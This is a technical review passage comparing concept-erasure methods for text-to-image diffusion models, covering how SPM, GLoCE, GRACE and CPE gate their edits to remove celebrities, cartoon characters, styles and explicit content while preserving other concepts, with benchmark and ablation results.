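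A human study offers indirect support. Li and colleagues compared their own method with RECE, another weight-editing method, by showing 30 people 50 images per method and asking whether the target was gone. For Snoopy, RECE's CLIP score was about 18 and theirs was about 23.5, but participants judged the character erased in 98.93% of votes for RECE and 98.20% for theirs. RECE got its lower scores by changing images more drastically, such as replacing Snoopy with an empty landscape. SPM was not in the study, but its score of 23.72 is very close to that of Li and colleagues' method. However, two methods with the same score can produce different images, and Li and colleagues had a reason to show that a moderate score is good enough.

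Alternatively, the safeguards may weaken the erasure itself. Anchoring could do this because its loss is heavily weighted and penalises any change at the anchors, so training favours an adapter that does little. To erase nudity, Lyu and colleagues weakened the anchoring and strengthened the adapter, which suggests that the default settings limited the erasure. A nudity detector then found 85.3% less nudity in the adapted model's images than in the original model's.

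The CLIP error rate also weakly supports this reading. If CLIP is choosing between "Mickey" and an empty prompt, SPM's usual surrogate, it might classify almost any cartoon figure as Mickey, and the error rate would then understate the erasure.

A lower score was also possible without much more damage to close neighbours. When Lyu and colleagues added Snoopy's adapter to Mickey's, the CLIP score for Mickey fell from 63.04 to 52.04 and the error rate rose from 13.50% to 39.50%. SpongeBob's FID rose only from 36.02 to 36.52, though the legislator's FID rose from 10.67 to 16.03. Snoopy's adapter alone had lowered Mickey's score by less than half a point. Unless the two experiments used different Mickey adapters, Mickey's own adapter had left a good deal, either of Mickey himself or of his surroundings, that Snoopy's adapter then removed.

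Neither reading explains the gate's effect in the ablation. All the test prompts contain the word "Mickey", so the token score is 1 and the gate should be fully open. The gated and ungated adapters should therefore produce the same images of the target, background included. Li and colleagues' Snoopy results fit this, with a CLIP score of 23.72 and the same FID with or without the gate. In the Mickey ablation, however, adding the gate raised the target's score by 8 to 9 points. The ungated runs may have used a strength above 1, or the code may have computed the gate differently from the published formula. Until someone resolves this, the ablation is poor evidence that the gate weakens erasure, and it may also overstate how much the gate reduces spillover.

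### Independent tests of erasure strength

In *UnlearnCanvas*, Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2024) measured erasure with classifiers trained to recognise objects and styles, instead of with CLIP. They made images of 20 kinds of object in 60 artistic styles and fine-tuned Stable Diffusion v1.5 on them so that it could draw every combination. The style classifier was right about 98% of the time on the fine-tuned model's images, so its errors should have little effect on the results.

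The main score for erasure is the share of images from target prompts that the classifier no longer assigns to the target. SPM scored 71.25% for objects and 60.94% for styles, so the classifier still recognised the target in about 29% and 39% of images. SPM preserved other concepts well. When a different object had been targeted, the classifier recognised the requested object in 90.79% of images. The equivalent figure for styles was 92.39%.

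*Look But Don't Touch with Sparse Autoencoders for Unlearning in Diffusion Models* (2026) lists the same object scores for SPM beside those of other methods, including ESD and two of the strongest alternatives.

| Method | Target erased | Other objects kept | Styles kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 92.15% | 55.78% | 44.23% |
| SPM | 71.25% | 90.79% | 81.65% |
| SalUn | 86.91% | 96.35% | 99.59% |
| G-SAE with PER | 94.02% | 96.11% | 95.87% |

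ESD and SPM show the usual tradeoff between erasure and preservation. SalUn, which retrains only the weights most sensitive to the target, and G-SAE with PER, the 2026 paper's own method, both beat SPM on all three measures. So, at least on this benchmark, a method can preserve well without erasing as weakly as SPM does.

Saha and colleagues found a similar result for everyday objects, with the erased object still visible in 34% of SPM's images. Together, the two studies make it unlikely that SPM's moderate CLIP scores reflect only the background. But neither study tested cartoon characters, and both scored only the complete method, so they don't show how much of the leakage comes from the safeguards.

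Repeating the Mickey ablation with a better measure would settle the question. Researchers could generate images from the same prompts and seeds with each of the four versions and ask people whether Mickey appears. At the scale of Li and colleagues' study, with 50 images per version and 30 participants, this would take 6,000 votes. If Lyu and colleagues are right, people will rarely see Mickey in any version. If the safeguards weaken erasure, people will see him most often in the version with both safeguards.

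An easier check would be to generate images from the same templates with "a man" or "a dog" in place of Mickey's name, then use CLIP to score each image against the word "Mickey". If these images without Mickey typically scored near 63, the full method would have removed about as much of him as the measure can detect, whereas a typical score near 45 would mean that much of him was still there.

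## Gates that read the image features

Because a single prompt gate cannot separate a target celebrity from someone else in the same picture, Lee and colleagues compute GLoCE's gate from image features instead. GLoCE attaches a small module to the output of layers in the U-Net and computes a separate gate for each image token, which is the layer's feature vector for one location in the half-finished image. For a token X, the module outputs

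f(X) = (1 − s(X)) X + s(X) (P∗X + b∗)

Here s(X) is the gate and P∗X + b∗ is the erased version of the token. When s(X) is 0, the token passes through unchanged, and when it is 1, the erased version replaces the token.

GLoCE calculates all the numbers in the module by applying formulas to a few generated images, so it needs no gradient training. Lee and colleagues report about two minutes of computing per concept on an Nvidia A6000 and about 100,000 added parameters, or 0.011% of Stable Diffusion v1.4.

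### How GLoCE rewrites a token

The procedure for celebrities runs as follows at each layer:

1. The original model draws three images of the target and three of each of several other concepts. The program records the tokens from steps 10 to 20 of a 50-step generation.
2. Principal component analysis finds the directions along which the target's tokens vary most. GLoCE keeps the top 16 as the columns of a matrix V_tar.
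3. To erase a token, the module subtracts the target's average token, μ_tar, and removes whatever part of the remainder lies along those 16 directions.
4. From what is left, it keeps only the part along the top two directions of the surrogate's tokens, V_map, and adds the surrogate's average token, μ_map.

Steps 3 and 4 amount to

P∗ = η V_map V_mapᵀ (I − V_tar V_tarᵀ)

b∗ = η μ_map − P∗ μ_tar

where I is the identity matrix and η, which is 1 for celebrities, scales the result.

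In a three-dimensional example, the target's average token is (5, 0, 0) and its main direction is the first axis. The surrogate's average token is (0, 0, 3) and its main direction is the second axis. For the token (7, 2, 1), subtracting the target's average gives (2, 2, 1). Removing the component along the first axis gives (0, 2, 1), keeping only the component along the second gives (0, 2, 0), and adding the surrogate's average gives (0, 2, 3).

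Lee and colleagues derived these formulas from LEACE, a method for removing concepts from language models. LEACE makes the smallest change to a feature that leaves no linear relation between the feature and the concept. GLoCE keeps this condition but makes the output close to the surrogate's features instead of the original token. It uses the surrogate's overall directions and average rather than matching each token of a target image to the token at the same place in a surrogate image, because one image may have a face where the other has a wall.

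The approach depends on concepts occupying few directions. Lee and colleagues found that, in a layer with 640 dimensions, only a small number of directions carried significant variation for any concept they examined. The drawback is that an open gate discards almost everything the layer computed for that location, including detail unrelated to the target. Other connections in the U-Net carry information past the layer, so the picture doesn't collapse, but the content of the erased region depends heavily on the gate being right.

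The paper calls the replacement a "mapping concept" and calls a generic concept inside the gate a "surrogate", which is easier to think of as a reference concept. For a celebrity, the replacements are three other celebrities from a pool generated by a language model, chosen because the text encodings of their names are least similar to the target's. With these replacements, Lee and colleagues found that a detector still recognised the target in 1.17% of images, compared with 10.50% for similar celebrities and 9.67% for "a person". They use three because with only one, the model may just draw that person instead.

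Zhang and colleagues found that distant surrogates did the most harm to other concepts in ungated methods. GLoCE preserved other people in 95.17% of images with distant celebrities as surrogates, 95.83% with similar celebrities, and 96.50% with "a person". These gaps are small enough to be chance in a test of 600 images, which suggests that the gate prevents most of the harm a distant surrogate would otherwise do to other concepts.

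### A gate for every image token

The gate scores each token's resemblance to the target and passes the score through a logistic function:

s(X) = σ(α (‖Vᵀ(X − β)‖² − γ))

The vector β is the average token of the reference concept, which is "a celebrity" when the targets are celebrities. Subtracting β from the target's tokens and taking the strongest remaining direction gives V. Without the subtraction, the strongest direction of George Clooney's tokens might mostly reflect features he shares with Morgan Freeman.

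The choice of reference affected how often the model still drew other celebrities recognisably. It did so in 95.17% of images with "a celebrity" as the reference, 93.83% with "a person", 91.33% with "an object" and 87.83% with an empty prompt.

Because V has one column in the celebrity experiments, the score is the square of a single dot product. Squaring discards the sign, so a token far from the reference in the direction opposite to the target scores as high as one equally far in the target's direction, and would open the gate by mistake.

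The threshold γ comes from anchor concepts. In GLoCE these are concepts that resemble the target, whereas SPM's anchors are text encodings sampled mostly from far away. The program takes the three concepts in the language model's pool whose text encodings are closest to the target's, generates images of them and finds the highest-scoring token each time. It uses the highest score because features that resemble the target may fill only a small part of a picture. The threshold and the steepness are then

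γ = mean of the highest scores + τ₁ × their variance

α = ln(u / (1 − u)) / τ₂

so that a token scoring τ₂ above the threshold gets a gate of u. In the preprint, Lee and colleagues set τ₁ to 1.5, τ₂ to 0.75 and u to 0.99, which makes α about 6.1. A token at the threshold then gets a gate of 0.5, a token 0.75 above it gets 0.99, and a token 0.75 below it gets 0.01.

If the anchors' highest scores average 10 with a variance of 1, the threshold is 11.5. A token scoring 12.25 is almost entirely replaced, and a token scoring 10.75 is almost untouched. A token scoring 10, as high as the most target-like token in an average anchor image, gets a gate of about 0.0001.

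Similar anchors work better than dissimilar ones. Using dissimilar anchors lowered recognition of other celebrities from 95.17% to 90.50%. One anchor did almost as well as 16. Anchoring on the same 100 celebrities that Lee and colleagues used to measure preservation raised the score only to 96.00%.

The formula for γ does not include the target's scores. It limits false openings on concepts like the anchors, but the target's tokens clear the threshold only if they score far enough above the anchors'. In a test with more columns in V, they did not, because the extra directions also raised the anchors' scores, which raised the threshold.

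| Columns in V | Target still recognised | Other celebrity still recognised |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.17% | 95.17% |
| 4 | 5.50% | 97.33% |
| 16 | 14.83% | 98.83% |

A richer description of the target therefore made the gate miss it more often.

### A target and another celebrity in one prompt

In the main test, Lee and colleagues used prompts that each name a target and one of 100 other celebrities, such as "A portrait of" followed by the two names. They kept only prompts for which GIPHY's detector recognised both people in the original model's image with a score of at least 0.99. They used 150 prompts for each single target and 600 for the test with 50 targets. An edited image counts as erased if the detector's first guess is not the target. The other celebrity counts as preserved only if the first guess is right with a probability of at least 0.9.

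None of the baselines has a gate. FMN and ESD fine-tune the model. ESD-x changes only the cross-attention layers, and ESD-u changes the layers outside cross-attention. UCE and RECE recompute the key and value matrices by formula, and MACE trains a low-rank adapter for each target and combines the adapters. The figures are the percentages of Stable Diffusion v1.4 images in which the detector recognised each person.

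| Method | Musk erased: Musk | Musk erased: other celebrity | 50 erased: target | 50 erased: other celebrity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FMN | 28.67 | 68.00 | 64.33 | 45.33 |
| ESD-x | 26.67 | 57.33 | 17.17 | 13.17 |
| ESD-u | 0.67 | 39.33 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| UCE | 2.00 | 56.67 | 0.00 | 20.67 |
| RECE | 0.67 | 24.67 | – | – |
| MACE | 0.00 | 70.67 | 9.50 | 81.83 |
| GLoCE | 0.67 | 95.33 | 1.17 | 95.17 |

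Several baselines erased Musk as thoroughly as GLoCE did, but none of them preserved the other person in more than about 70% of images. GLoCE's results were similar for Anne Hathaway, Anna Kendrick and Bill Clinton, with the other celebrity recognised in 95% to 97% of images and the target in 2% or fewer. With 50 targets, MACE came closest to GLoCE, but it had the advantage of training with 100 celebrities as anchors.

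The comparison omits SPM. A single prompt gate cannot separate two faces in one image, but SPM's regulator varies by location and might partly protect the second face. The test therefore does not show how much a token gate gains over a prompt gate combined with such a regulator.

Filtering the prompts also makes the task cleaner than ordinary use, because every test image began with two faces that the detector recognised almost perfectly. Faces that are small, turned away or poorly drawn could give the gate a weaker signal.

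The advantage was much smaller for objects. When Lee and colleagues erased "dog" from prompts that also named another object, the other object still appeared in 92.37% of GLoCE's images and 90.68% of ESD's, while the dog remained in 5.08% of GLoCE's images and 14.41% of ESD's. When they erased "airplane", the other object still appeared in 94.92% of GLoCE's images and 84.75% of ESD's. Two celebrities share far more features than a dog and an unrelated object do, so ungated edits are more likely to damage the second celebrity.

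GLoCE's advantage may also be smaller in other settings. On Stable Diffusion 3, it preserved the other celebrity in only about three-quarters of images, and *Neighbor-Aware Localized Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* reports that GLoCE degrades other concepts while removing the target.

### How much of the result comes from the gate

Lee and colleagues removed one component at a time and repeated the test with 50 targets.

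| Version | Target still recognised | Other celebrity still recognised |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 1.17% | 95.17% |
| Without removing the target's directions | 2.17% | 95.33% |
| Without projecting onto the surrogate's directions | 3.00% | 94.67% |
| Without the shift b∗ | 6.67% | 93.50% |
| Without the gate | 0.67% | 74.83% |

Only the gate has a large effect on the other person. Removing the gate raised the number of images in which that person was lost from about 29 of 600 (5%) to 151 (25%). It also improved erasure by three images, or half a percentage point.

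Most of the erasure comes from b∗, which moves tokens towards the surrogate's average. With b∗ but neither projection, the detector recognised the target in 3.00% of images. Larger values of η move tokens further in the same direction. Raising η from 1 to 3 cut recognition of the target from 1.17% to 0.83%, but also cut recognition of the other person from 95.17% to 91.17%.

The sweep of τ₁, which sets how far the threshold lies above the anchors' scores, shows the trade-off between the two kinds of gate error. Here the spillover column gives the share of images in which the detector no longer recognised the other celebrity.

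| τ₁ | Leakage: target still recognised | Spillover: other celebrity lost | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.67% | 19.83% | 88.33 |
| 1.0 | 1.67% | 14.17% | 91.66 |
| 1.5 | 1.17% | 4.83% | 96.97 |
| 3.0 | 6.50% | 2.17% | 95.62 |

Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 1.5 removed three-quarters of the spillover without increasing leakage. Raising it further reduced spillover by another 2.66 points but increased leakage by 5.33. This would be expected if most of the target's tokens score well above the anchors' and a smaller group scores only slightly above them.

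The percentages measure the gate only indirectly, since the detector can still find a face that has changed. The scores at the chosen setting also match the main results exactly, so Lee and colleagues appear to have tuned the threshold on the same 600 prompts they used to report GLoCE's performance. Results on new prompts might be slightly worse.

The reported settings for these numbers also differ between versions of the paper. In the CVPR version, Lee and colleagues report the same accuracies but set τ₁ to 2.5 and τ₂ to a thousandth of τ₁. That makes α about 1,838, so the gate is practically an on-off switch. The sweep of τ₁ has the same four rows of results, but they are now labeled 0.5, 1.0, 2.5 and 5.0.

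The sharper gate did better in one test in the conference appendix, where increasing τ₂ from 0.001 to 0.1 times τ₁ lowered recognition of other celebrities from 95.17% to 90.67%. The preprint uses an even larger τ₂, half of τ₁.

However, a second test in the appendix is hard to reconcile with the first. Lowering u from 0.99 to 0.8 cut recognition to 88.67%, yet by the formula for α, that gate was still three times as steep as one that scored 93.83% in the first test. Both tests should change only the steepness, so either something else changed between runs or one set of labels is wrong. The released code may show which. Until someone checks it, the evidence for a trade-off is stronger than the evidence for any particular threshold.

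### One gate for a whole layer

GRACE, from September 2026, has one gate value for each layer at each denoising step. Gong and colleagues take 500 prompts that involve the target and weight each by its CLIP similarity to the target's name, so that clearer examples count for more. They then find the principal directions of the resulting features and keep enough of them to cover more than 99% of the weighted variation. For Ariana Grande, that took between 6 and 12 directions in layers with 640 or 1,280 dimensions.

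During generation, the program averages a layer's features over all locations to get one vector, h, and measures how much of its length lies within the target's directions:

E = ‖Vᵀh‖ / ‖h‖

gate = σ(40 (E − τ)), with τ = √(K/C) + 0.03

K is the number of directions and C is the number of dimensions in the layer. The term √(K/C) is the typical value of E for a vector that points in a random direction. On average, such a vector spreads its squared length evenly over the C dimensions, so K of them hold K/C of it, and the square root converts this to a share of its length.

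With 8 directions in 1,280 dimensions, √(K/C) is 0.079 and the threshold is 0.109. A vector at the chance value of 0.079 gets a gate of σ(−1.2), or 0.23, so at this steepness the 0.03 margin only partly closes the gate for vectors that match the directions by chance. GRACE's separate time factor suppresses the adapter during the early steps, but once that factor reaches one, these vectors still get nearly a quarter of the adapter's effect.

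Gong and colleagues state that √(K/C) is neither an upper bound nor a guarantee for real features, because these do not point in random directions. A trained network's features usually share a large common component. If that component overlaps the target's directions, E will be high for every prompt.

GLoCE reduces this problem by subtracting the reference concept's average and measuring the scores of similar concepts before setting its threshold. GRACE sets its threshold without using other concepts, so no one has to choose anchors, but this procedure doesn't check whether the directions are specific to the target. Gong and colleagues note that the small number of directions in their own measurements shows that the target's features are compact, but not that they are specific to the target.

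### What averaging over the image loses

The average discards where in the picture the target is, and this can cause both kinds of gate error.

A small target can be missed. In a simplified case, suppose the features at the target's locations lie entirely along the target's directions, and the features everywhere else are identical to one another and at right angles to them. With the threshold of 0.109, the gate depends on how much of the picture the target fills:

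| Share of the picture | E | Gate |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.053 | 0.09 |
| 10% | 0.110 | 0.51 |
| 20% | 0.243 | 0.995 |

The adapter would have almost no effect on a character in the background but would act at full strength on the same character in close-up. Real features elsewhere in the picture vary and partly cancel out in the average, which would reduce this difference. GLoCE scores each token separately, so in this simplified case the character's size would not matter.

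When GRACE's gate opens, it opens for every location in the layer. In a portrait of a target and another celebrity, both faces get the same gate value, so the gate does not protect the second face. The adapter can still change the two faces differently because it processes each location's features separately, and training penalises changes outside the target's directions.

Averaging may also help. A single token might show only a patch of hair or a sleeve, which is little evidence of who is in the picture, and one misleading token affects an averaged signal less. Neither paper tests this. Gong and colleagues report no test with a target and a neighbour in the same prompt, and they cite GLoCE but do not use it as a baseline. The argument that token gates do better on such prompts is strong, but it is based on how the two gates work, not on a direct comparison.

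### GRACE's results

Gong and colleagues ran most of their experiments on Stable Diffusion v1.5. In this test they erased Snoopy. The FIDs measure how much the model's images of three other characters after the erasure differ from the original model's.

| Method | CLIP score, Snoopy | FID, Winnie the Pooh | FID, Hello Kitty | FID, Pikachu |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | 28.32 | – | – | – |
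| ESD | 25.44 | 37.08 | 33.14 | 26.52 |
| MACE | 23.50 | 58.41 | 86.81 | 91.78 |
| SPEED | 20.90 | 25.97 | 25.71 | 21.43 |
| SPM | 19.38 | 26.63 | 21.99 | 32.37 |
| GRACE | 20.07 | 25.23 | 21.07 | 19.74 |

GRACE changed all three neighbours least, but its lead over SPM was clear only for Pikachu and was about one point for Winnie the Pooh and Hello Kitty. SPM also lowered Snoopy's CLIP score slightly more than GRACE did.

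SPM's scores in this table also differ from earlier ones. When Li and colleagues reran SPM on Stable Diffusion v1.4, Snoopy's CLIP score was 23.72 and Pikachu's FID was 19.82, almost the same as GRACE's. The SPM adapter in GRACE's comparison erased more and did more damage than the one in Li's rerun, which suggests a stronger setting. ESD also did better than SPM on Pikachu, the reverse of what Lyu and colleagues found. SPM's settings could account for much of GRACE's lead there.

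GRACE also uses CLIP for both training and scoring. Its adapter learns to produce images whose CLIP encodings match the prompt's encoding minus the part that points towards the target. The method is therefore partly trained to get a low CLIP score for the target, and detectors or human judges would be a more independent check.

To test the gate's contribution, Gong and colleagues erased nudity with and without it, then generated images from everyday captions. With the gate, the FID against the original model's images was 19.27 and the CLIP score was 25.38. Without it, the FID rose to 27.50 and the CLIP score fell to 22.15. The unedited model's CLIP score was 26.73.

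The gate clearly limited spillover, but the test cannot show whether it weakens erasure, because every version in the ablation had a nudity rate of 0%. A weaker gate or a harder target could have revealed a difference. The test also did not include closely related concepts, such as people in swimwear.

Gong and colleagues did not repeat the perfect score on other models. They trained separate adapters for each model and tested them on ordinary prompts, without an attacker.

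| Model | Unsafe images, unedited | Unsafe images, GRACE | Unsafe images, SPM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion v2.1 | 43.8% | 11.1% | 19.1% |
| SDXL | 31.6% | 10.7% | 15.3% |
| FLUX.1-schnell | 30.0% | 12.6% | 18.3% |

These tests show that a feature gate can work in FLUX's transformer layers as well as in a U-Net. They cover only nudity, so they do not show whether the gate still protects one character or celebrity while erasing another.

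On Stable Diffusion v1.5, Gong and colleagues also erased 50 celebrities, using prompts that named one person at a time. The detector recognised the erased celebrities in 3.29% of images and the remaining celebrities in 83.02%, compared with 90.12% for the original model. In a similar test on v1.4, GLoCE kept 88.38%, compared with 90.86% for the original model, but the two tests used different sets of celebrities.

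## Learned gates and the case against purely linear edits

GLoCE and GRACE compute their gates by formula from features that the model produces for sample prompts. In *Concept Pinpoint Eraser* (CPE), which Lee and colleagues presented at ICLR 2025, the gate instead learns through gradient training when to open, based on the prompt's encoding. They justify the gate with a mathematical argument that linear edits alone may not preserve other concepts.

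### The argument against linear edits

Many erasure methods change only the cross-attention matrices that turn a prompt's encoding into keys and values. Replacing such a matrix W with W + ΔW is the same as adding a linear module beside it, because the new output for an encoding E is WE + ΔWE. An ungated LoRA is the special case in which ΔW = BA.

Lee and colleagues first limit how far a cross-attention layer's output can move:

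change in output ≤ Σ (C₁‖ΔW_k E‖ + C₂‖ΔW_v E‖)

The sum runs over the layer's attention heads, and the constants depend on the original weights and the size of the inputs. Erasing a target requires ΔWE to be large for the target's encodings, but guaranteeing that another concept survives requires it to be small for that concept's encodings.

They then ask how small ΔWE can be on average. They assume that the tokens of all other concepts fall into clusters, where cluster r has a share π_r of the tokens, a centre μ_r and the same variance σ_r² in every direction. The expected disturbance is then

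E‖ΔWE‖² = C₃‖ΔW‖² + Σ π_r ‖ΔWμ_r‖²

where C₃ is proportional to the average variance. The second term vanishes if ΔW maps every cluster's centre to zero. The first term vanishes only if ΔW itself is zero. Stronger erasure tends to need a larger ΔW, which disturbs everything else more.

### What the argument leaves open

The unavoidable part of the disturbance may be very small. The smallest ΔW that moves a target token e by a vector δ has ‖ΔW‖² = ‖δ‖²/‖e‖². A token from a cluster whose centre is orthogonal to e then moves by an expected squared distance of σ²‖δ‖²/‖e‖². Encodings in Stable Diffusion v1.4 have 768 dimensions, so if the target's tokens vary as much as other tokens, ‖e‖² is at least about 768σ², and the disturbance is at most about 1/768 of the target's squared change. Fifty mutually orthogonal targets would raise this bound to about 6.5%. A real edit must move many encodings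 of each target, which raises the figure further, but most of the risk probably comes from the second term, through neighbours whose centres lie close to the target's.

The assumption of equal variance in every direction also matters, because a linear edit can act along a direction in which other concepts barely vary with little effect on them. For example, suppose other tokens have a variance of 1 along one axis and 0.01 along another, and ΔW responds only to the second axis. The first term is then 0.01, whereas it would be 1 if both variances were 1.

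SPEED, the weight-editing method of Li and colleagues, uses such directions. It restricts its updates with null-space constraints to preserve the meanings of non-target concepts, according to *Localized Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models via High-Level Representation Misdirection* (2026). In the GRACE experiments, SPEED changed concepts close to Snoopy almost as little as GRACE did. Researchers are still developing linear edits. *Empty SPACE* (2026) presents a closed-form edit to cross-attention that produces a sparse matrix and takes an explicit list of concepts to preserve.

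The first inequality is also only an upper limit on the change in the layer's output, so the change can be small even when the limit is high. Lee and colleagues assume that a change in the layer can carry through to the picture. Their result therefore shows only that a linear edit might damage other images, not that it must. It does not count against SPM, whose prompt gate already makes the edit nonlinear.

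The argument is about cross-attention, which some newer models lack. *Haste Makes Waste?* (2026) notes that in FLUX and Stable Diffusion 3.5 the corresponding edits apply to the initial layers that project the text. The formula for the average disturbance would still hold, because it covers any matrix that multiplies text encodings, but the limit on the layer's output would need a new derivation.

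Lee and colleagues show that a perfect switch, one that outputs 1 for the target's encodings and 0 for all others, would cut the expected disturbance to zero. They concede that such a switch is infeasible, so only experiments can show how close a learned gate comes to this ideal.

### CPE's residual attention gate

CPE adds a module R beside each key and value matrix. For a prompt with m tokens, the module computes

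R(E) = U₄ᵀU₃ · EA · S

A = softmax((U₁E)ᵀ(U₂E) / √m)

S = diag(sigmoid(vᵀEA))

The matrices U₁ to U₄ and the vector v are learned. The calculation has three steps:

1. The matrix A blends the prompt's tokens, so that each position gets a weighted average of all of them.
2. The module takes the dot product of each blend with v and passes it through a sigmoid, the same curve as the logistic function. This gives every position its own gate between 0 and 1.
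3. The module multiplies each blend by its gate, passes it through the low-rank adapter U₄ᵀU₃, and adds the result to the original key or value.

This is a prompt gate, since it uses only the text, but it can open for one word and stay nearly shut for another. All cross-attention layers share U₁, U₂ and v, because whether a prompt names the target does not depend on the layer. Each celebrity's module has about 75,000 parameters, less than 0.01% of the model.

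The blending helps when two people share a first name, as in Lee and colleagues' example of erasing Bill Clinton while keeping Bill Murray. CLIP encodes text from left to right, so its encoding of "Bill" is the same whichever surname follows. The blend at "Bill" can include the surname, so the gate can differ between the two men. SPM's token score would give "Bill Murray" a gate of at least 0.5 if each first name and surname is one token.

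The sigmoid keeps the module nearly inactive on other concepts. If the target's blend scores 4 and a neighbouring concept's scores −4, their gates are 0.982 and 0.018. A linear response, like that of SPM's regulator, would push the neighbour as hard as the target, in the opposite direction. But a blend that scores 0 still gets a gate of 0.5, so training has to push the scores of other concepts well below zero.

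### Anchors close to the target

The erasing loss gives the edited keys and values for the target this goal:

WE_sur − ηW(E_tar − E_sur)

where E_tar and E_sur are the encodings of the target and the surrogate. SPM sets a goal of the same form for the model's noise estimate. Because CPE's goal concerns only the keys and values, training does not need to run the rest of the U-Net. The surrogate is "a person" for celebrities and "real photograph" for artistic styles.

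The attention anchoring loss, E‖R(E_anc)‖, penalises any output from the module on the encodings of anchor concepts. For each target celebrity, CPE picks the 50 most similar names from a pool of 500 that ChatGPT generated, and adds 100 phrases that mean roughly "celebrities". CPE therefore mainly protects concepts near the target, where SPM's latent anchoring samples least. Lee and colleagues add random noise to the anchors and blend them in pairs to stop the module from memorising them.

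When the only anchors were captions of everyday photographs, a detector recognised other celebrities in 81.56% of images, compared with 88.26% for the chosen mixture of anchors. But anchoring can also protect the targets by mistake. Raising the noise scale from 0.001 to 0.01 raised recognition of the erased celebrities from 0.37% to 23.56%, probably because some noisy anchors landed near the targets' encodings. Increasing the weight of the anchoring loss 100-fold raised recognition of the targets to 34.74%.

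### Alternating with learned encodings

A nonlinear gate can also fit its training examples too tightly. If it trains on only a few encodings of the target, it may open for those and stay shut for others. Lee and colleagues counter this by alternating between two kinds of training:

1. The module trains for 1,800 steps to erase the target.
2. With the module frozen, 16 vectors train to undo its work. Added to the target's encoding, they should bring the keys and values back to what the original model would produce.
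3. The module trains for another 450 steps, now erasing the target both with and without the added vectors.

Steps 2 and 3 repeat over several stages, which raises the training time on an Nvidia A6000 from about two minutes per celebrity to seven, or about six hours for 50 celebrities. On ordinary prompts, the repetition cut recognition of the targets from 2.23% to 0.37% with almost no effect on other concepts. It made a much larger difference against prompts that an attacker had optimised.

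### Results on celebrities, styles and explicit content

Lee and colleagues ran all these tests on Stable Diffusion v1.4. The first three columns of results come from erasing 50 celebrities and the last two from erasing 100 artistic styles. The paper reports KID multiplied by 100.

| Method | Targets recognised | Other celebrities recognised | KID, art styles | CLIP score, erased styles | Celebrities recognised after erasing styles |
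|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | 91.35% | 90.86% | – | 29.63 | 90.86% |
| ESD-x | 7.30% | 10.39% | 1.20 | 20.89 | 81.41% |
| UCE | 0.09% | 34.42% | 5.59 | 21.31 | 3.71% |
| MACE | 3.29% | 84.64% | 0.47 | 22.59 | 10.79% |
| CPE | 0.37% | 88.26% | 0.01 | 20.67 | 89.80% |

After MACE erased 100 painters and illustrators, the model could rarely draw a recognisable celebrity, although celebrities have little to do with artistic styles. MACE protects the concepts in its anchor set well but others poorly. CPE preserved whole categories that its anchors did not cover.

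The result for other celebrities is harder to interpret because some of them were also anchors. The published anchor list for Hugh Jackman includes eight of the 100 test celebrities, including Keanu Reeves and Ben Affleck. MACE again had a bigger advantage of this kind, because it used all the test celebrities as anchors. The comparison also includes no other gated method, so it does not show whether a learned gate works better than a fixed formula such as SPM's. Each test prompt named only one celebrity, so the results do not show how well the gate separates two names in one prompt.

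For explicit content, the program generated images from 4,703 prompts that tend to produce offensive pictures. A detector found 743 exposed body parts in the unedited model's images, 111 with MACE, 89 with RECE and 40 with CPE. In this test, CPE and MACE erased four words ("nudity", "naked", "erotic" and "sexual"), while RECE erased only "nudity". When CPE also erased only "nudity", the count was 65, so roughly half of its lead over RECE came from the other three words.

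### How much the nonlinearity adds

The ablation with 50 celebrities tests the argument about linear edits most directly. One version kept the losses and alternating training but replaced the gated module with a plain low-rank adapter.

| Version | Targets recognised | Other celebrities recognised | KID, art styles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 0.37% | 88.26% | 0.01 |
| Plain linear adapter | 9.83% | 83.96% | 1.83 |
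| Simpler "gate only" design | 1.13% | 84.34% | 0.19 |
| No anchoring loss | 0.07% | 72.54% | 0.12 |
| No alternating training | 2.23% | 88.31% | 0.01 |

The linear adapter left more of the targets visible and did more damage, especially to artistic styles, which were not among the anchors. Removing the anchoring loss mostly harmed other celebrities. So the gate mattered most for protecting distant concepts, and anchoring for protecting close ones. This fits the theory, since a linear module that preserves its anchors can still disturb other encodings.

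The test doesn't completely isolate the effect of nonlinearity. When CPE has several modules, it applies only the one with the highest gate to each token. Without gates, the 50 linear adapters had to be combined in some other way, which could have caused part of the damage. A test with one target would avoid this problem.

The gate can be very small. With the rank of U₁ and U₂ cut from 16 to 1, the target celebrities were recognisable in 0.74% of images and other celebrities in 87.63%.

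### One update for a varied concept

CPE erases a named person with one small module, but a concept like violence covers many kinds of scene. Removing a weapon from a street scene may require quite different changes from removing blood from a portrait. A fixed adapter changes its layer's weights in the same way for every prompt. In *Gaussian Core LoRA*, Gong and colleagues argue that such an adapter ends up averaging the changes that different scenes need.

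For example, suppose half of the target prompts need an update of (1, 0) and the other half need (0, 1). The fixed update with the smallest squared error is (0.5, 0.5), which has a squared error of 0.5 on each prompt. Making the update stronger might suppress both kinds of scene, but it would also disturb harmless prompts nearby.

Gong and colleagues split this error into variation between clusters of prompts, which they call modes, and variation within them. Choosing the update by cluster removes only the variation between clusters. To check that the clusters matter for erasure, they compared the directions in which training would change the adapter for different prompts. For violence, the average cosine similarity was 0.21 between prompts in the same cluster and 0.06 between prompts in different clusters. For sexual content, it was 0.24 and 0.12. The directions were therefore more similar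 within clusters, but still quite different.

### Gaussian Core LoRA's gate, router and core

The method first builds 1,000 target prompts by filling templates with subjects and modifiers. It averages the encodings of each prompt's tokens into one vector, compresses the vector to a smaller one, z, and fits a mixture of Gaussian clusters to the results. A statistical criterion that penalises extra clusters chose three for hate, four for sexual content and five for violence. Because the prompts come from templates, some clusters may reflect the templates more than the ways people actually write. The update to each layer is then

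ΔW(z) = g(z) · B C(z) A

A and B are ordinary LoRA matrices that all prompts share. The gate g controls whether the adapter acts, and the core C adjusts the adapter's effect.

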